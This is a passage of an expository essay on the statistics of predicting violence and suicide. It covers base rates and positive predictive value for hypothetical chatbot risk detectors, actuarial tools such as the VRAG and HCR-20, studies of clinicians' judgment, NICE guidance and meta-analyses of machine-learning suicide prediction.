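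The second review has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, so it multiplies the odds by 16 in both columns. After it, most of the suicide flags are correct, but seven in eight of the users still flagged for violence are harmless. About three of the ten users who are preparing violence have also been missed, because the detector failed to flag one and the reviewer dismissed about two.

The first column counts expressions of suicidal intent. If it counted suicide attempts that week, the base rate would be lower and so would the PPV.

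### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

Multiplying by 16 is correct only if the two stages make errors independently. In an example from Petersen's textbook chapter *Prediction*, where errors are independent, a person has a 28.5% chance of having HIV after one positive test and a 98% chance after a second. But if something in the person's blood caused a false positive on the first test, it will probably cause another when the laboratory repeats the test.

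The 1,000 harmless users whom the violence detector flags are the ones whose conversations looked most like plans for violence, so they are not a random sample of harmless users. Some may be writing a thriller without telling the chatbot that it is fiction. A reviewer who wrongly keeps 5% of ordinary harmless conversations might well keep a much larger share of these.

Suppose a tenth of the false flags come from realistic fiction that the reviewer always mistakes for real, and the reviewer keeps 5% of the other false flags. Then 145 false flags remain instead of 50, and the PPV is about 5%, not 13%. If half of the false flags come from such fiction, 525 remain and the PPV is about 1.4%. If the second stage only runs the same model on the same text again, it may keep every flag, which would leave the PPV at 0.9%.

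A company therefore has to measure its second stage on conversations the first stage has flagged. It also helps if the reviewer has information the detector lacked, such as the user's earlier conversations or answer to a direct question. Vrieze notes that truly independent evidence is rare, and that the correlation between two tests may differ between people who have the condition and people who don't.

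### How the time window and the group change the base rate

A base rate depends on the period it covers. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, give the example of patients leaving a psychiatric hospital, of whom 6.5% harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks. With a likelihood ratio of 20, a flag would have a PPV of 58% for the year and 30% for the four weeks. Staff usually need the shorter forecast because they have to decide whom to see first. A company deciding whether to send someone to a user's home tonight needs a forecast for hours or days, for which the base rate is even lower.

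False alarms accumulate over time. A suicide detector that raises 9,985 false alarms per million users each week would raise about 520,000 in a year, although many would be about the same people.

The choice of group can matter even more. Spittal and colleagues calculated what a flag with a likelihood ratio of 10 would mean in several groups over one year:

| Group and outcome | Base rate | PPV |
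|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The last two rows describe the same patients. The PPV is much higher in the last row because self-harm is far more common than suicide, so a PPV is hard to interpret without knowing exactly which outcome was predicted.

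A company could raise its PPV by scanning only users who have mentioned a past suicide attempt, but it would then miss anyone at risk who hasn't mentioned one. The detector might also work less well within this smaller group, especially if it relies heavily on mentions of past attempts, which everyone in the group has made. The table's constant likelihood ratio of 10 is therefore a simplification.

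### Why studies with half cases exaggerate PPV

Rare outcomes are also hard to study. Fanshawe and Fazel consider a risk factor that doubles a 1% risk. To detect its effect reliably, a study needs over 5,000 people if half of the population has the factor, and over 14,000 if a tenth has it. In the violence example, with ten cases per million users, a researcher would have to follow ten million users to find 100 real cases.

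A case-control study avoids this by starting from the outcome. The researcher collects people who attempted suicide (the cases) and people who didn't (the controls), often in equal numbers, and tests whether a method can tell them apart. This is an efficient way to find risk factors, but equal groups set the sample's base rate at 50%, and any PPV calculated from the sample depends on that rate.

Spittal and colleagues list two self-harm studies whose algorithms had the same likelihood ratio, 6.2, but whose samples had very different base rates. Cansel (2023) compared Turkish emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy controls, and 45% of the 218 people in the sample were cases. Coley (2021) followed about 530,000 American mental health outpatients, of whom 0.7% harmed themselves within 90 days. The PPV was 83.5% in the Turkish study and 4.0% in the American one.

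A reader who knows the real base rate can correct this by putting it into Bayes' rule. It is harder to correct the sensitivity or specificity, which may also be too high because people who have attempted suicide are easier to tell apart from healthy controls than from other psychiatric patients. Among the self-harm studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled, case-control studies had an AUC of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 82%, while studies that followed a whole group had an AUC of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 46%.

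A model trained on data in which half the patients are cases can perform poorly when tested at a realistic base rate. Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction*, trained models on Maryland health records with one living patient for every patient who had died by suicide, then tested them on samples with about one suicide per 436 patients. The AUC was about 0.9, but the PPV was 1.4% in hospital records and 2.5% in insurance records.

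Training on the full sample raised the PPV in the hospital records to 71%, but it cut sensitivity from 79% to 14%. Every model flagged only patients whose predicted chance of suicide was at least 50%, and a model trained on data in which suicide is rare predicts so high a chance for very few patients. The 71% also depends on the suicide rate in the sample. At the general population's yearly rate of about 14 suicides per 100,000, the same likelihood ratio would give a PPV of about 13%.

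The same thing would happen if a company tested the violence detector from the example on 500 conversations with users who were preparing violence and 500 with users who weren't. It would flag 450 conversations in the first group and probably one or none in the second, so its PPV would be about 99.9% in the test, compared with 0.9% in use.

### Explicit threats

A user who states a plan outright, naming a victim and a day, has supplied much better evidence than a risk score. Base rates may then seem not to apply, as in Meehl's example of the professor whose broken leg makes the usual odds irrelevant.

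Explicit threats have a higher likelihood ratio, but their meaning still depends on how many other people write the same thing. Suppose that four of the ten users preparing violence name a victim and a day, and that 50 of the other 999,990 users write something just as explicit because they are furious, writing fiction or testing the chatbot. The likelihood ratio is then about 8,000, and an explicit threat raises the chance that a user is preparing violence from 0.001% to about 7%. That increase would justify a closer look, but 50 of the 54 users who wrote such messages are harmless, and the other six users preparing violence made no explicit threat.

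If only one harmless user in the million wrote that way, the PPV would be 80%. The PPV therefore depends on how many harmless users write that way, which nobody can learn by reading the threat more carefully. A broken leg is different because people in hip casts almost never go to the cinema, whereas many people who make threats never carry them out.

The objection holds if the detector is only meant to find messages that express intent, because an explicit message is then nearly conclusive. But the same message is much weaker evidence that the person will act, because, as Fanshawe and Fazel point out, most patients with suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide.

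Kitchen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis showing that the risk of suicide among people with suicidal thoughts depends heavily on whether they are psychiatric patients. Among people who were not patients, those with suicidal thoughts had 3.9 times the odds of dying by suicide as those without. Among patients, they had 3.2 times the odds, so the association was about equally strong. But over about nine years, 0.3% of the non-patients with suicidal thoughts died by suicide, compared with 3.9% of the patients with such thoughts. A company that sees only a message often cannot tell whether the person who wrote it is a psychiatric patient.

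## Predicting violence: unaided judgment, scored instruments and structured professional judgment

Predictions of violence are hard to test because the people professionals consider most dangerous usually stay locked up. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied Johnnie Baxstrom equal protection of the law by holding him in a hospital for the criminally insane after his sentence had ended, without a new hearing on whether he was still dangerous. The state then moved nearly 1,000 patients in his position to ordinary psychiatric hospitals, where the predictions about them could be tested. Steadman (2000), in *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*, recounts that two psychiatrists had certified each of these patients as mentally ill and dangerous.

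The new hospitals set up secure wards and taught their staff judo, but these precautions proved mostly unnecessary. *Operation Baxstrom After One Year* reports that the hospitals released more than 200 of the patients within a year and certified only seven as too dangerous for a civil hospital. Monahan's *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior* reports that 20% of the patients assaulted someone, in hospital or outside, during the first four years. Researchers also followed 121 patients who had returned to the community, for an average of two and a half years. Courts convicted nine of them of a crime, but only one of a violent crime. In Steadman's summary, the psychiatrists were wrong about four patients for every one they were right about.

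These figures don't show how well a psychiatrist would do after a fresh examination. The patients had spent an average of 14 years in institutions, and many were well into middle age when they moved. About half were still in civil hospitals four years later, according to *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972), so they had fewer chances to hurt anyone. The releases do show that a certificate of dangerousness could keep someone confined for years when the risk was fairly low.

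Age and criminal record separated the patients better than the certificates did. Steadman's team gave each patient a score from 0 to 15 for the seriousness of their criminal record. Of 98 patients who returned to the community, 36 were under 50 and scored at least 5. Eleven of those 36 (31%) later behaved violently, compared with three of the other 62 (5%). Detaining all 36 would have stopped most of the violence, but it would also have meant detaining 25 people who were not later violent. Predicting violence for these 36 and no one else produced 28 errors, whereas predicting it for nobody would have produced 14. The team had also chosen the cut-offs after seeing the outcomes, so the rule would probably do worse on new patients.

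### Monahan's "one out of three"

Monahan's 1978 review covered eight attempts to predict violence, some by clinicians and some by formula. In all eight, most of the people marked as dangerous had no later record of the predicted behaviour. The worst result came from California, where officials used case histories and psychiatric reports to classify 7,000 parolees. Over a year, 3.1 per 1,000 of the "potentially aggressive" group committed a violent crime, compared with 2.8 per 1,000 of the rest.

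In a 1981 book, Monahan concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one out of three predictions of violence over several years, even among institutionalized patients who had been violent before. Justice Blackmun used this figure in his dissent in *Barefoot v. Estelle*, a death-penalty case, to argue that psychiatric testimony about future dangerousness is wrong two times out of three.

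"One out of three" is a positive predictive value, though, so it depends on the base rate as well as on the clinicians. Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, shows this with a study by Kozol and colleagues, in which at least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examined each offender. Of the 49 offenders they judged dangerous, 35% committed a serious assault within five years, compared with 8% of the 386 they judged safe. The base rate was 11%, so the offenders judged dangerous had roughly three times the average risk. The likelihood ratio for a judgment of "dangerous" was a little over 4, which means the clinicians' judgments were informative, but only modestly so.

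Mossman converted the results of four of the long-term studies of clinicians into AUCs, which don't depend on the base rate in the same way. The AUCs were 0.48, 0.58, 0.76 and 0.82, with an average of 0.67. The lowest was for psychiatrists who had assessed 256 defendants found unfit to stand trial. Of the defendants they judged dangerous, 14% were later rearrested for a violent crime, compared with 16% of those they judged not dangerous.

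The highest figure deserves less weight because it came from the Patuxent Institution in Maryland, where the outcome was any new offence, violent or not. The patients whom staff recommended for release also continued treatment on parole, which may have helped keep their reoffending down to 7%. The average of 0.67 is rough because the clinicians in all four studies gave only a yes or no, so Mossman had to assume the shape of the rest of each curve. Forecasts for the next few days had an average AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for those covering one to six months, so there was little sign that clinicians did much better over short periods.

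### A fairer test of unaided judgment

Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993) designed a better study in *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others*. They recruited patients at the emergency department of a psychiatric hospital in Pittsburgh and identified 357 whom clinicians expected to be violent in the next six months. They matched each one with a patient of the same age group, race, sex and admission status who had not caused this concern. Matching made the test harder because clinicians could not improve their results by knowing, for example, that young men are more often violent than old women.

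The researchers also looked for violence that never reached a court. They interviewed each patient and someone who knew the patient well, and checked official records. An incident counted if the patient had laid hands on anyone or threatened anyone with a weapon. By this measure, 53% of the patients who had worried the clinicians were violent, compared with 36% of the others.

With 100 patients from each group, the clinicians would have been right about 53 of the first and 64 of the second, or 117 out of 200, compared with about 100 by guessing. Their judgment therefore added only a little to what age, race and sex could show. For women, it was no better than chance, which Steadman explains by the clinicians' underestimating how often the women were violent.

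About 45% of these patients were violent within six months, far more than arrest records would have shown. This also casts doubt on the earlier studies, because some of the people they counted as false alarms must have hit a relative who never called the police.

Clinicians may need more than a patient's file to predict violence. In *Who will behave violently in the next two years?*, Jarrett (2006) describes a study in which 67 psychologists, psychiatrists, nurses and social workers could not tell from old admission evaluations and notes which patients had become violent. The same researchers had earlier found that pooling several clinicians' judgments gave accurate predictions even though the individual judgments were poor, perhaps because their errors partly cancelled out.

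### How the VRAG turns a file into a percentage

The developers of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide started with 618 violent offenders with mental disorders from a secure hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. They followed these men for an average of almost seven years after discharge, and 31% faced a new charge or conviction for violence (Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues, 2014, *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide*). They then searched the men's files for facts that separated those who reoffended from those who didn't.

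Each fact about a man is weighted by how far the reoffending rate among men who share it differs from the average of 31%, with one point for roughly every five percentage points. If 46% of the men with some characteristic reoffended, which is 15 percentage points above the average, having it adds 3 to a man's score. If only 21% of the men without it reoffended, lacking it subtracts 2.

The finished instrument has 12 items. The one with the most weight is a score on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a rating of traits such as callousness and impulsiveness. Others include drinking problems, trouble at primary school, age at the time of the offence and failure on an earlier conditional release. Surprisingly, a diagnosis of schizophrenia lowers the score, and so does having badly injured the victim. The comparison is with the other violent offenders in the hospital, many of whom had personality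 disorders and a higher risk of reoffending, so the weights don't mean that schizophrenia makes people safer than the general public.

The developers sorted the total scores into nine bins. Rossegger's team later scored 206 violent and sexual offenders in Zurich in the same way and followed them for seven years:

| VRAG score | Share of original sample | Violent again, original sample | Violent again, Zurich |
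|---|---|---|---|
| −22 or less | 1.8% | 0% | nobody in this bin |
| −21 to −15 | 11.5% | 8% | 10% |
| −14 to −8 | 16.3% | 12% | 0% |
| −7 to −1 | 18.0% | 17% | 10% |
| 0 to 6 | 18.8% | 35% | 15% |
| 7 to 13 | 15.5% | 44% | 19% |
| 14 to 20 | 12.0% | 55% | 32% |
| 21 to 27 | 4.7% | 76% | 50% |
| 28 or more | 1.5% | 100% | 43% |

If a clerk scored Martin, the invented patient awaiting discharge, at 3 on the VRAG, his chance of violent reoffending would be 35% according to the manual. That figure covers about seven years, but the ward staff want to know his risk over the next year. His remark about the neighbour would not change his score, because the VRAG has no item for threats.

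In Zurich the VRAG ranked people about as well as violence instruments usually do, with an AUC of 0.72. But in nearly every bin fewer men reoffended than the manual predicted, and only 15% of those with Martin's score did. The base rate was 18% in Zurich, compared with 31% in the Canadian sample. Some bins also contained very few men. The 100% in the bottom row comes from about nine Canadians, and the 43% from three of seven men in Zurich.

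Steadman's more practical complaint is that most of the VRAG's items cover a person's history, which treatment can't change, so a high score does little to help staff decide what to do.

Steadman and colleagues tried a different kind of actuarial tool with 939 patients from ordinary psychiatric wards. They used a classification tree, in which the answer to each question determines the next one. About 5% of the patients classified as low-risk were violent within 20 weeks, compared with about 45% of those classified as high-risk. The researchers left the remaining 27% unclassified because they thought a tool can't sensibly sort everyone. They derived the risk groups from the same data they used to calculate these rates, so the gap would probably be narrower among other patients.

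### What the HCR-20 leaves to the assessor

The HCR-20's developers took its 20 factors from published research instead of fitting them to one group of offenders. Assessors rate each factor 0, 1 or 2. These ratings have no statistical weights, and Steadman calls the division into three levels arbitrary. The HCR-20 has no table for converting ratings into percentages, so the assessor has to decide the risk level.

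This lets an assessor consider facts that the VRAG ignores, such as whether the person is likely to meet a particular victim. Monahan's 1981 book, *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*, discusses the killing behind the *Tarasoff* case. A man told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman who had rejected him. He harmed nobody during the two months she was away, and murdered her soon after she came home. A score based on his history would not have changed while she was away. If Martin's neighbour has moved to another city, an assessor using the HCR-20 can take that into account.

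The changeable factors seem to matter, but they are harder to use in a forecast than their link with violence suggests. Coid, Kallis and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients*, followed 409 patients whom secure units in England and Wales had discharged to the community. About 14% were violent in the first six months. The total for the ten historical factors had an AUC of only 0.60, and the item for past violence was no better than chance, at 0.49. The units had detained these patients after violent or criminal behaviour, so the item could hardly distinguish between them.

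The five clinical factors, which include violent thoughts and instability, did better. Ratings for one six-month period predicted violence in the next with an AUC of 0.67. When the researchers compared ratings with violence in the same six months, the AUC was 0.82. Coid and colleagues argue that risk factors can come and go quickly, and that treatment should target those present when violence happens.

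However, the 0.82 doesn't show that staff could have predicted the violence. Within a six-month window, nobody could tell whether a patient had become unstable before or after an assault, and a rater who knew about the assault might well have rated the patient as less stable. The result does give staff a reason to reassess patients often.

### Scores against structured judgment

The VRAG does not predict violence much better than the HCR-20, although wider research comparing formulas with clinicians might suggest that it should. Fazel, Singh and colleagues, in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (2012), compared studies of nine common instruments and found no sign that actuarial ones predicted better than those that end in a professional's judgment.

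One explanation is that structured judgment already has much of what makes formulas work. An assessor who must rate every factor first is less likely to fixate on a calm manner or an alarming remark. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two kinds of instrument were mostly tested on different people, and differences between the studies could mask a real difference between the instruments.

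For sexual offenders, however, Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's 2009 analysis of 118 samples found that actuarial scores predicted best, followed by structured judgment and then unaided judgment. Actuarial tools for this group, such as the Static-99, mostly count facts about age, past offences and victims.

Evidence on overrides also favours the score. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found three studies in which assessors could adjust an actuarial score, and the adjusted scores predicted less accurately in all three. In 2012 Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo reported the same for more than 26,000 offenders in Ontario. Assessors there mostly used overrides to raise the risk level, especially often for sexual offenders, for whom accuracy fell the most. These studies provide some of the evidence on deliberate overrides that Grove and Meehl lacked in 1996, but they can't rule out that a few overrides, made for exceptional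 reasons, were right.

Structured judgment may predict violence about as well as a score, but letting people alter a finished score tends to make it less accurate. These findings are compatible because an assessor who uses the HCR-20 forms one judgment from a full set of ratings, while someone who overrides a score often adjusts it for a fact it already includes, such as the seriousness of the last offence.

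### How often the instruments are right

Fazel and colleagues collected results for 24,847 people in 73 samples from 13 countries. They left out the studies used to develop the instruments, and the original researchers gave them unpublished figures for most of the people. Almost 24% offended over an average of about four years. In the PPVs below, ratings of moderate and high risk both count as a flag.

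| Outcome the tools predict | Examples | Median base rate | Median PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent offending | VRAG, HCR-20 | 32% | 41% |
| Sexual offending | Static-99 | 17% | 23% |
| Any offending | Psychopathy Checklist-Revised | 28% | 52% |

A flag from the violence tools raised a person's estimated risk of violence only from about 32% to 41%. The tools flagged 92% of the people who became violent, but also 64% of those who didn't. In a group with the median base rate of violence, the tools would flag almost three quarters of everyone assessed.

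A low rating was much more informative. The negative predictive value was 91%, so 9% of those rated low risk became violent, compared with 32% overall. Fazel and colleagues express this as a "number safely discharged", which is 1 / (1 − 0.91) − 1, or about ten people released without violence for each one who becomes violent. Negative predictive value was also high for the sexual-offending tools and lower for the general ones. Fazel and colleagues suggest using the instruments to screen out people at low risk and oppose using them alone to decide on sentencing or release.

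If only people rated high risk are flagged, the tools raise far fewer false alarms but miss more of the people who become violent. Fazel and colleagues point out that the tools' median AUC of 0.72 is similar to those of well-known scores for predicting heart disease. But a false alarm about violence can keep someone in a locked ward for another year, which is worse than the unnecessary pill that may follow a false alarm about heart disease.

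The rate of violence among people labelled "high risk" also varies widely. Across 57 samples with 13,045 people, the median rate in this group was 12.9% a year, but in half of the samples the rate was either below 6.5% or above 19%. For the VRAG alone, it ranged from 6.5% to 75% a year. The most extreme figures arise partly because some studies lasted less than a month, and a few assaults in three weeks convert to a very high yearly rate. But some of the variation is real. Where the people not rated high risk were more violent, those rated high risk were too, as Bayes' rule would predict. A court therefore learns little from being told that someone is "high risk" unless it also knows how often people in that setting are violent.

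Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, looked only at patients after discharge from secure hospitals, which is the decision Martin's ward faces in a milder form. They found 50 studies of 36 tools, with 10,460 patients. Four tools had enough independent tests on at least 100 patients to pool their results for violent reoffending:

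| Tool | Tests pooled | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| H10 (the HCR-20's historical factors) | 3 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.79 |
| HCR-20, version 2 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.72 |
| VRAG | 4 | 0.69 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Static-99 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.53–0.73 |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking means little. The Static-99 was also at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for sexual offending. The ten historical factors predicted about as well as all 20 items, so there is no sign here that the clinical and future-oriented items improve a forecast over several years. That fits with Coid's evidence that current symptoms matter most at the time, since a patient's mood at discharge may have little bearing on violence three years later.

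Ogonah's team rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because the researchers had analysed their data poorly or left out basic results. Only one study reported calibration, and only nine reported figures such as sensitivity or PPV. A hospital could therefore seldom learn from this research how many false alarms to expect, or whether a stated risk of 35% was correct, though the rating doesn't prove that the AUCs are too high. Nearly all the studies relied on official records of reoffending, so they missed much of the kind of violence that Lidz and colleagues found by asking about it. Only two studies, of 71 and 45 patients, looked at women alone. Ogonah's team left out the newest version of the HCR-20 because too few studies had tested it.

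Even so, the 2025 review by Viljoen and colleagues found that scores on such tools predict violence better than clinicians' unaided judgment does.

### Does a group's rate apply to one person?

Even if the VRAG's percentages were accurate, some psychologists would object to telling a court that Martin has a 35% chance of violence. In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that the margin of error around such a figure is tolerable for a group but so wide for one person that the figure is almost meaningless.

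Their argument uses a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, the Wilson interval. If a share p of n people reoffend, the 95% interval runs from the lower to the upper value of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

About 116 men in the VRAG's original sample had scores from 0 to 6, and 35% of them reoffended. Putting n = 116 into the formula gives an interval from 27% to 44%. To get a margin of error for an individual, Hart and colleagues set n to 1, which gives an interval from about 3% to 91%.

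Critics, including Hanson and Howard in 2010, replied that the second calculation doesn't measure the instrument's precision. Setting n = 1 gives the uncertainty in a rate estimated from one person, but the 35% was estimated from 116 people. If researchers followed a million men with Martin's score and exactly 35% reoffended, they would know the group's rate almost perfectly, yet the "individual" interval would still be 3% to 91%, because one person either reoffends or doesn't.

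The critics are right about the statistics. A 35% risk already reflects uncertainty about what Martin will do, so adding a very wide margin of error counts the same uncertainty twice.

But there are good reasons to distrust the 35% that have nothing to do with setting n to 1. The original sample was small, which left a range of 27% to 44%. The rate also may not hold elsewhere, and in Zurich it was 15%. A larger sample would narrow the range and local data would give a local rate, but someone would still have to choose which group to compare Martin with, as in Meehl's example of his own heart valve and daily walk. A careful report to a court would say how often people with similar scores had reoffended, where, and over what period. It would not present 35% as something the assessor had measured in Martin.

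### Whether using an instrument prevents violence

An accurate forecast prevents violence only if someone acts on it and the action works. In 2015, Coid and colleagues knew of only one randomized trial of a structured professional judgment instrument, and it had found no reduction in violence.

That trial, which Troquete and colleagues published in 2013, involved 632 clients of Dutch outpatient clinics for offenders with mental disorders. Some case managers used a structured assessment of their clients' strengths and risks to plan care with them, while others worked as usual. Violent and criminal incidents became less common in both groups, with no significant difference between them. However, about a third of the clients in the assessment group were never assessed, so the trial measured the effect of trying to introduce the method more than the effect of using it.

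Coid overlooked trials on hospital wards in claiming more broadly that there was no evidence of any standardized assessment preventing violence. In a Swiss trial from 2008, Abderhalden and colleagues had nurses on acute psychiatric wards score new patients on a short checklist of behaviour such as confusion, irritability and threats. When a patient scored high, staff had to consider preventive steps. Severe aggressive incidents fell by 41% on these wards, more than on wards without the checklist. Coercive measures, such as seclusion, also fell. In 2011, Van de Sande and colleagues found a larger effect on four Dutch wards, where aggressive incidents fell by about two thirds relative to the comparison wards.

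These trials were small, and the nurses knew which wards were using the checklist, which could have affected what they recorded. The trials also tested the checklist together with the response to it, so nobody can say how much of the benefit came from better prediction and how much from extra attention to difficult patients. The conditions were unusually favourable too, because the forecast covered hours rather than years and the staff were already in the building. A nurse who saw a patient growing agitated could immediately talk to them or move them somewhere quieter, then check an hour later whether it had helped.

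## Predicting suicide and self-harm: clinicians, scales and machine learning

In 1983 the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny reported a follow-up of 4,800 patients from the psychiatric wards of a US Veterans Administration hospital. His team had rated each patient on most of the measures then thought to predict suicide. Over about five years, 67 died by suicide. Pokorny used the ratings to pick out a high-risk group of 803 patients. Thirty of them (3.7%) died by suicide, compared with 37 of the other 3,997 (0.9%).

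The high-risk patients were four times as likely to die by suicide as the rest. But 773 of the 803 did not, and more than half of the suicides were in the other group. Pokorny tried other ways of combining the ratings, but they all missed many suicides and raised far too many false alarms. He concluded that nobody could yet identify which patients would die by suicide.

In 2017 Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies from the previous fifty years. The studies had followed people over time to see whether factors such as depression, hopelessness or earlier self-harm predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour. On average, a factor predicted them only slightly better than chance, with an AUC below 0.6, and predictions were no more accurate in recent studies than in old ones. But most of the studies tested factors one at a time, so the results can't show how well a clinician or a formula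 could predict by combining them.

### How well clinicians predict

Clinicians judge suicide risk every day, but they seldom write down a forecast that researchers can check. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke et al., 2021) pooled 102 prediction models, only ten of which used clinicians' judgment. It compared the models by odds ratio, which is the odds of suicide among people marked as higher-risk divided by the odds among everyone else. (Pokorny's figures give an odds ratio of about 4.2.) The pooled odds ratio was 4.7 for clinicians (margin of error 2.1 to 10.9) and 11.6 for machine learning (6.0 to 22.3). Older research on clinicians and formulas would suggest the same order, but the margins of error overlapped and the difference was not statistically significant.

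*Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes a much larger comparison by Bentley and colleagues at 12 hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Clinicians asked 89,957 patients about suicidal thoughts, plans and past behaviour, then rated each patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers trained models on the 87 items clinicians recorded during these assessments. They then checked hospital records for emergency visits after a suicide attempt in the next 90 days.

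| Where the assessment took place | Attempted suicide within 90 days | AUC of clinicians' rating | AUC of model using the same assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinic | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Hospital ward | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The models did better than the clinicians in all three settings, using only information the clinicians had supplied. As with Einhorn's biopsy ratings, the experts seem to have collected useful facts but lost much of their value when combining them. Part of the gap may be due to the clinicians' four-level rating, which gave many patients the same score. The clinicians' ratings were least accurate in the emergency department, where attempts were most common and a good forecast would have been most useful.

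Most of the models' alarms were false, despite the better AUC. Spittal and colleagues report that Bentley's model had a PPV of 2.2% for attempts within 180 days, so about 98 of every 100 flagged assessments were false alarms.

*Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks*, a study at the Australian service Barwon Health, also found that a model predicted risk better than clinicians did. Clinicians there had to complete a checklist when a patient entered care, every 91 days after that, and at discharge, mainly to document for legal reasons that they had considered suicide risk. Clinicians who fill in a form for that reason may not be making their best forecast, so the comparison may understate how well they can predict risk.

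### Questionnaires and scales

Hospitals have also used short scales that add up points for factors such as past self-harm and drinking. HQIP (2018), a body that commissions audits of British health care, cites a review in which such scales had a pooled PPV of 5% for suicide. Some patients rated low-risk also died by suicide.

The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* summarizes a 2017 study that tested scales at several hospitals on patients who had come in after harming themselves. Most scales predicted no better than the clinician's or the patient's own rating, and some did considerably worse. A fixed rule can have badly chosen items or weights, so these results are consistent with the research in which formulas usually matched or beat experts.

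Another approach is to ask people directly. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, asks how often patients have had thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks. Simon and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, cite their earlier finding that patients who answered "nearly every day" were six times as likely to die by suicide within 90 days as those who answered "not at all". But a third of the attempts and deaths were among patients who had reported no such thoughts, and the 6% of patients who reported them on more than half the days accounted for only 35%.

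### Why NICE advises against scales and risk categories

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for health services in England, tells clinicians in *Self-harm* (2022) not to use scales, other risk assessment tools, or categories of low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. It also tells them not to use a score or category to decide who gets treatment or whom to discharge.

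NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) gives the committee's reasons. Its members believed that the tools could not predict self-harm accurately, and they had seen services offer some treatments only to people rated "high" risk. A patient wrongly rated low risk could therefore miss out on care they needed. The committee also thought that categories make risk look fixed, so staff might miss a new danger that arose after the assessment.

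The review contains very little evidence for this policy. The committee looked for studies comparing patients who had received a risk assessment with patients who had not, but found no such studies. It relied instead on two British studies that did not meet its inclusion criteria. One compared assessments by psychiatrists and mental health nurses, and the other compared assessments by emergency staff and mental health staff. Neither reported suicides. The committee based most of its recommendations on its members' experience.

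The NICE committee also decided against calling for more research on machine learning, although its review question had specifically included the topic. It reasoned that new evidence would be unlikely to affect practice. That is hard to justify, since a much more accurate tool would weaken one of the committee's main objections. Accuracy studies of existing scales support NICE's advice not to withhold treatment because of a low score, but they don't show that patients do better when a service stops using risk categories.

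According to Spittal and colleagues, the US Preventive Services Task Force does not advise primary care doctors to screen their patients for suicide risk. The US Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, however, recommends asking all patients over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts.

### Fifty-three studies of machine learning

NICE's guidance would be harder to defend if machine learning had overcome the scales' inaccuracy. Spittal and colleagues tested whether it had by pooling 53 studies published between 2015 and 2025, which covered 35 million records and 249,000 suicides or episodes of self-harm. They counted only suicides and self-harm treated in hospital, and excluded studies that relied on self-reported attempts. Most of the algorithms used health records, insurance claims or national registers.

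| Outcome and study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, whole group followed | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm, whole group followed | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm, whole group followed | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

The sensitivity of 82% comes only from case-control studies, which tend to exaggerate accuracy. Some of these studies, such as Fernandes (2018) and Edgcomb (2023), tested whether software could find suicidal behaviour already described in patients' records, not whether it could predict future behaviour. In studies that followed a whole group, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide.

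Spittal and colleagues calculated the PPVs in the table using average yearly base rates from the studies that followed whole groups, such as 0.7% for suicide. A likelihood ratio of 10 gave PPVs of 0.1%, 17% and 66% in the low-, medium- and high-risk groups described earlier.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no more accurate than the older scales, and not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment. They also assessed the algorithms against 12 standard criteria for a screening programme. The algorithms met one criterion, because researchers understand how common suicide is and whom it affects, and partly met another, because there is some agreement on what to do after a positive result.

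Their figure for missed cases depends on the threshold. Where a study reported several, they used the one that flagged the highest-scoring 5% of people. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but produced far more false alarms. In the study by Simon and colleagues, flagging the top 25% of visits to mental health specialists instead of the top 5% raised sensitivity for suicide from 48% to 80%. But the likelihood ratio fell from about 10 to about 3, and the share of flagged visits followed by a suicide within 90 days fell from 0.26% to 0.08%.

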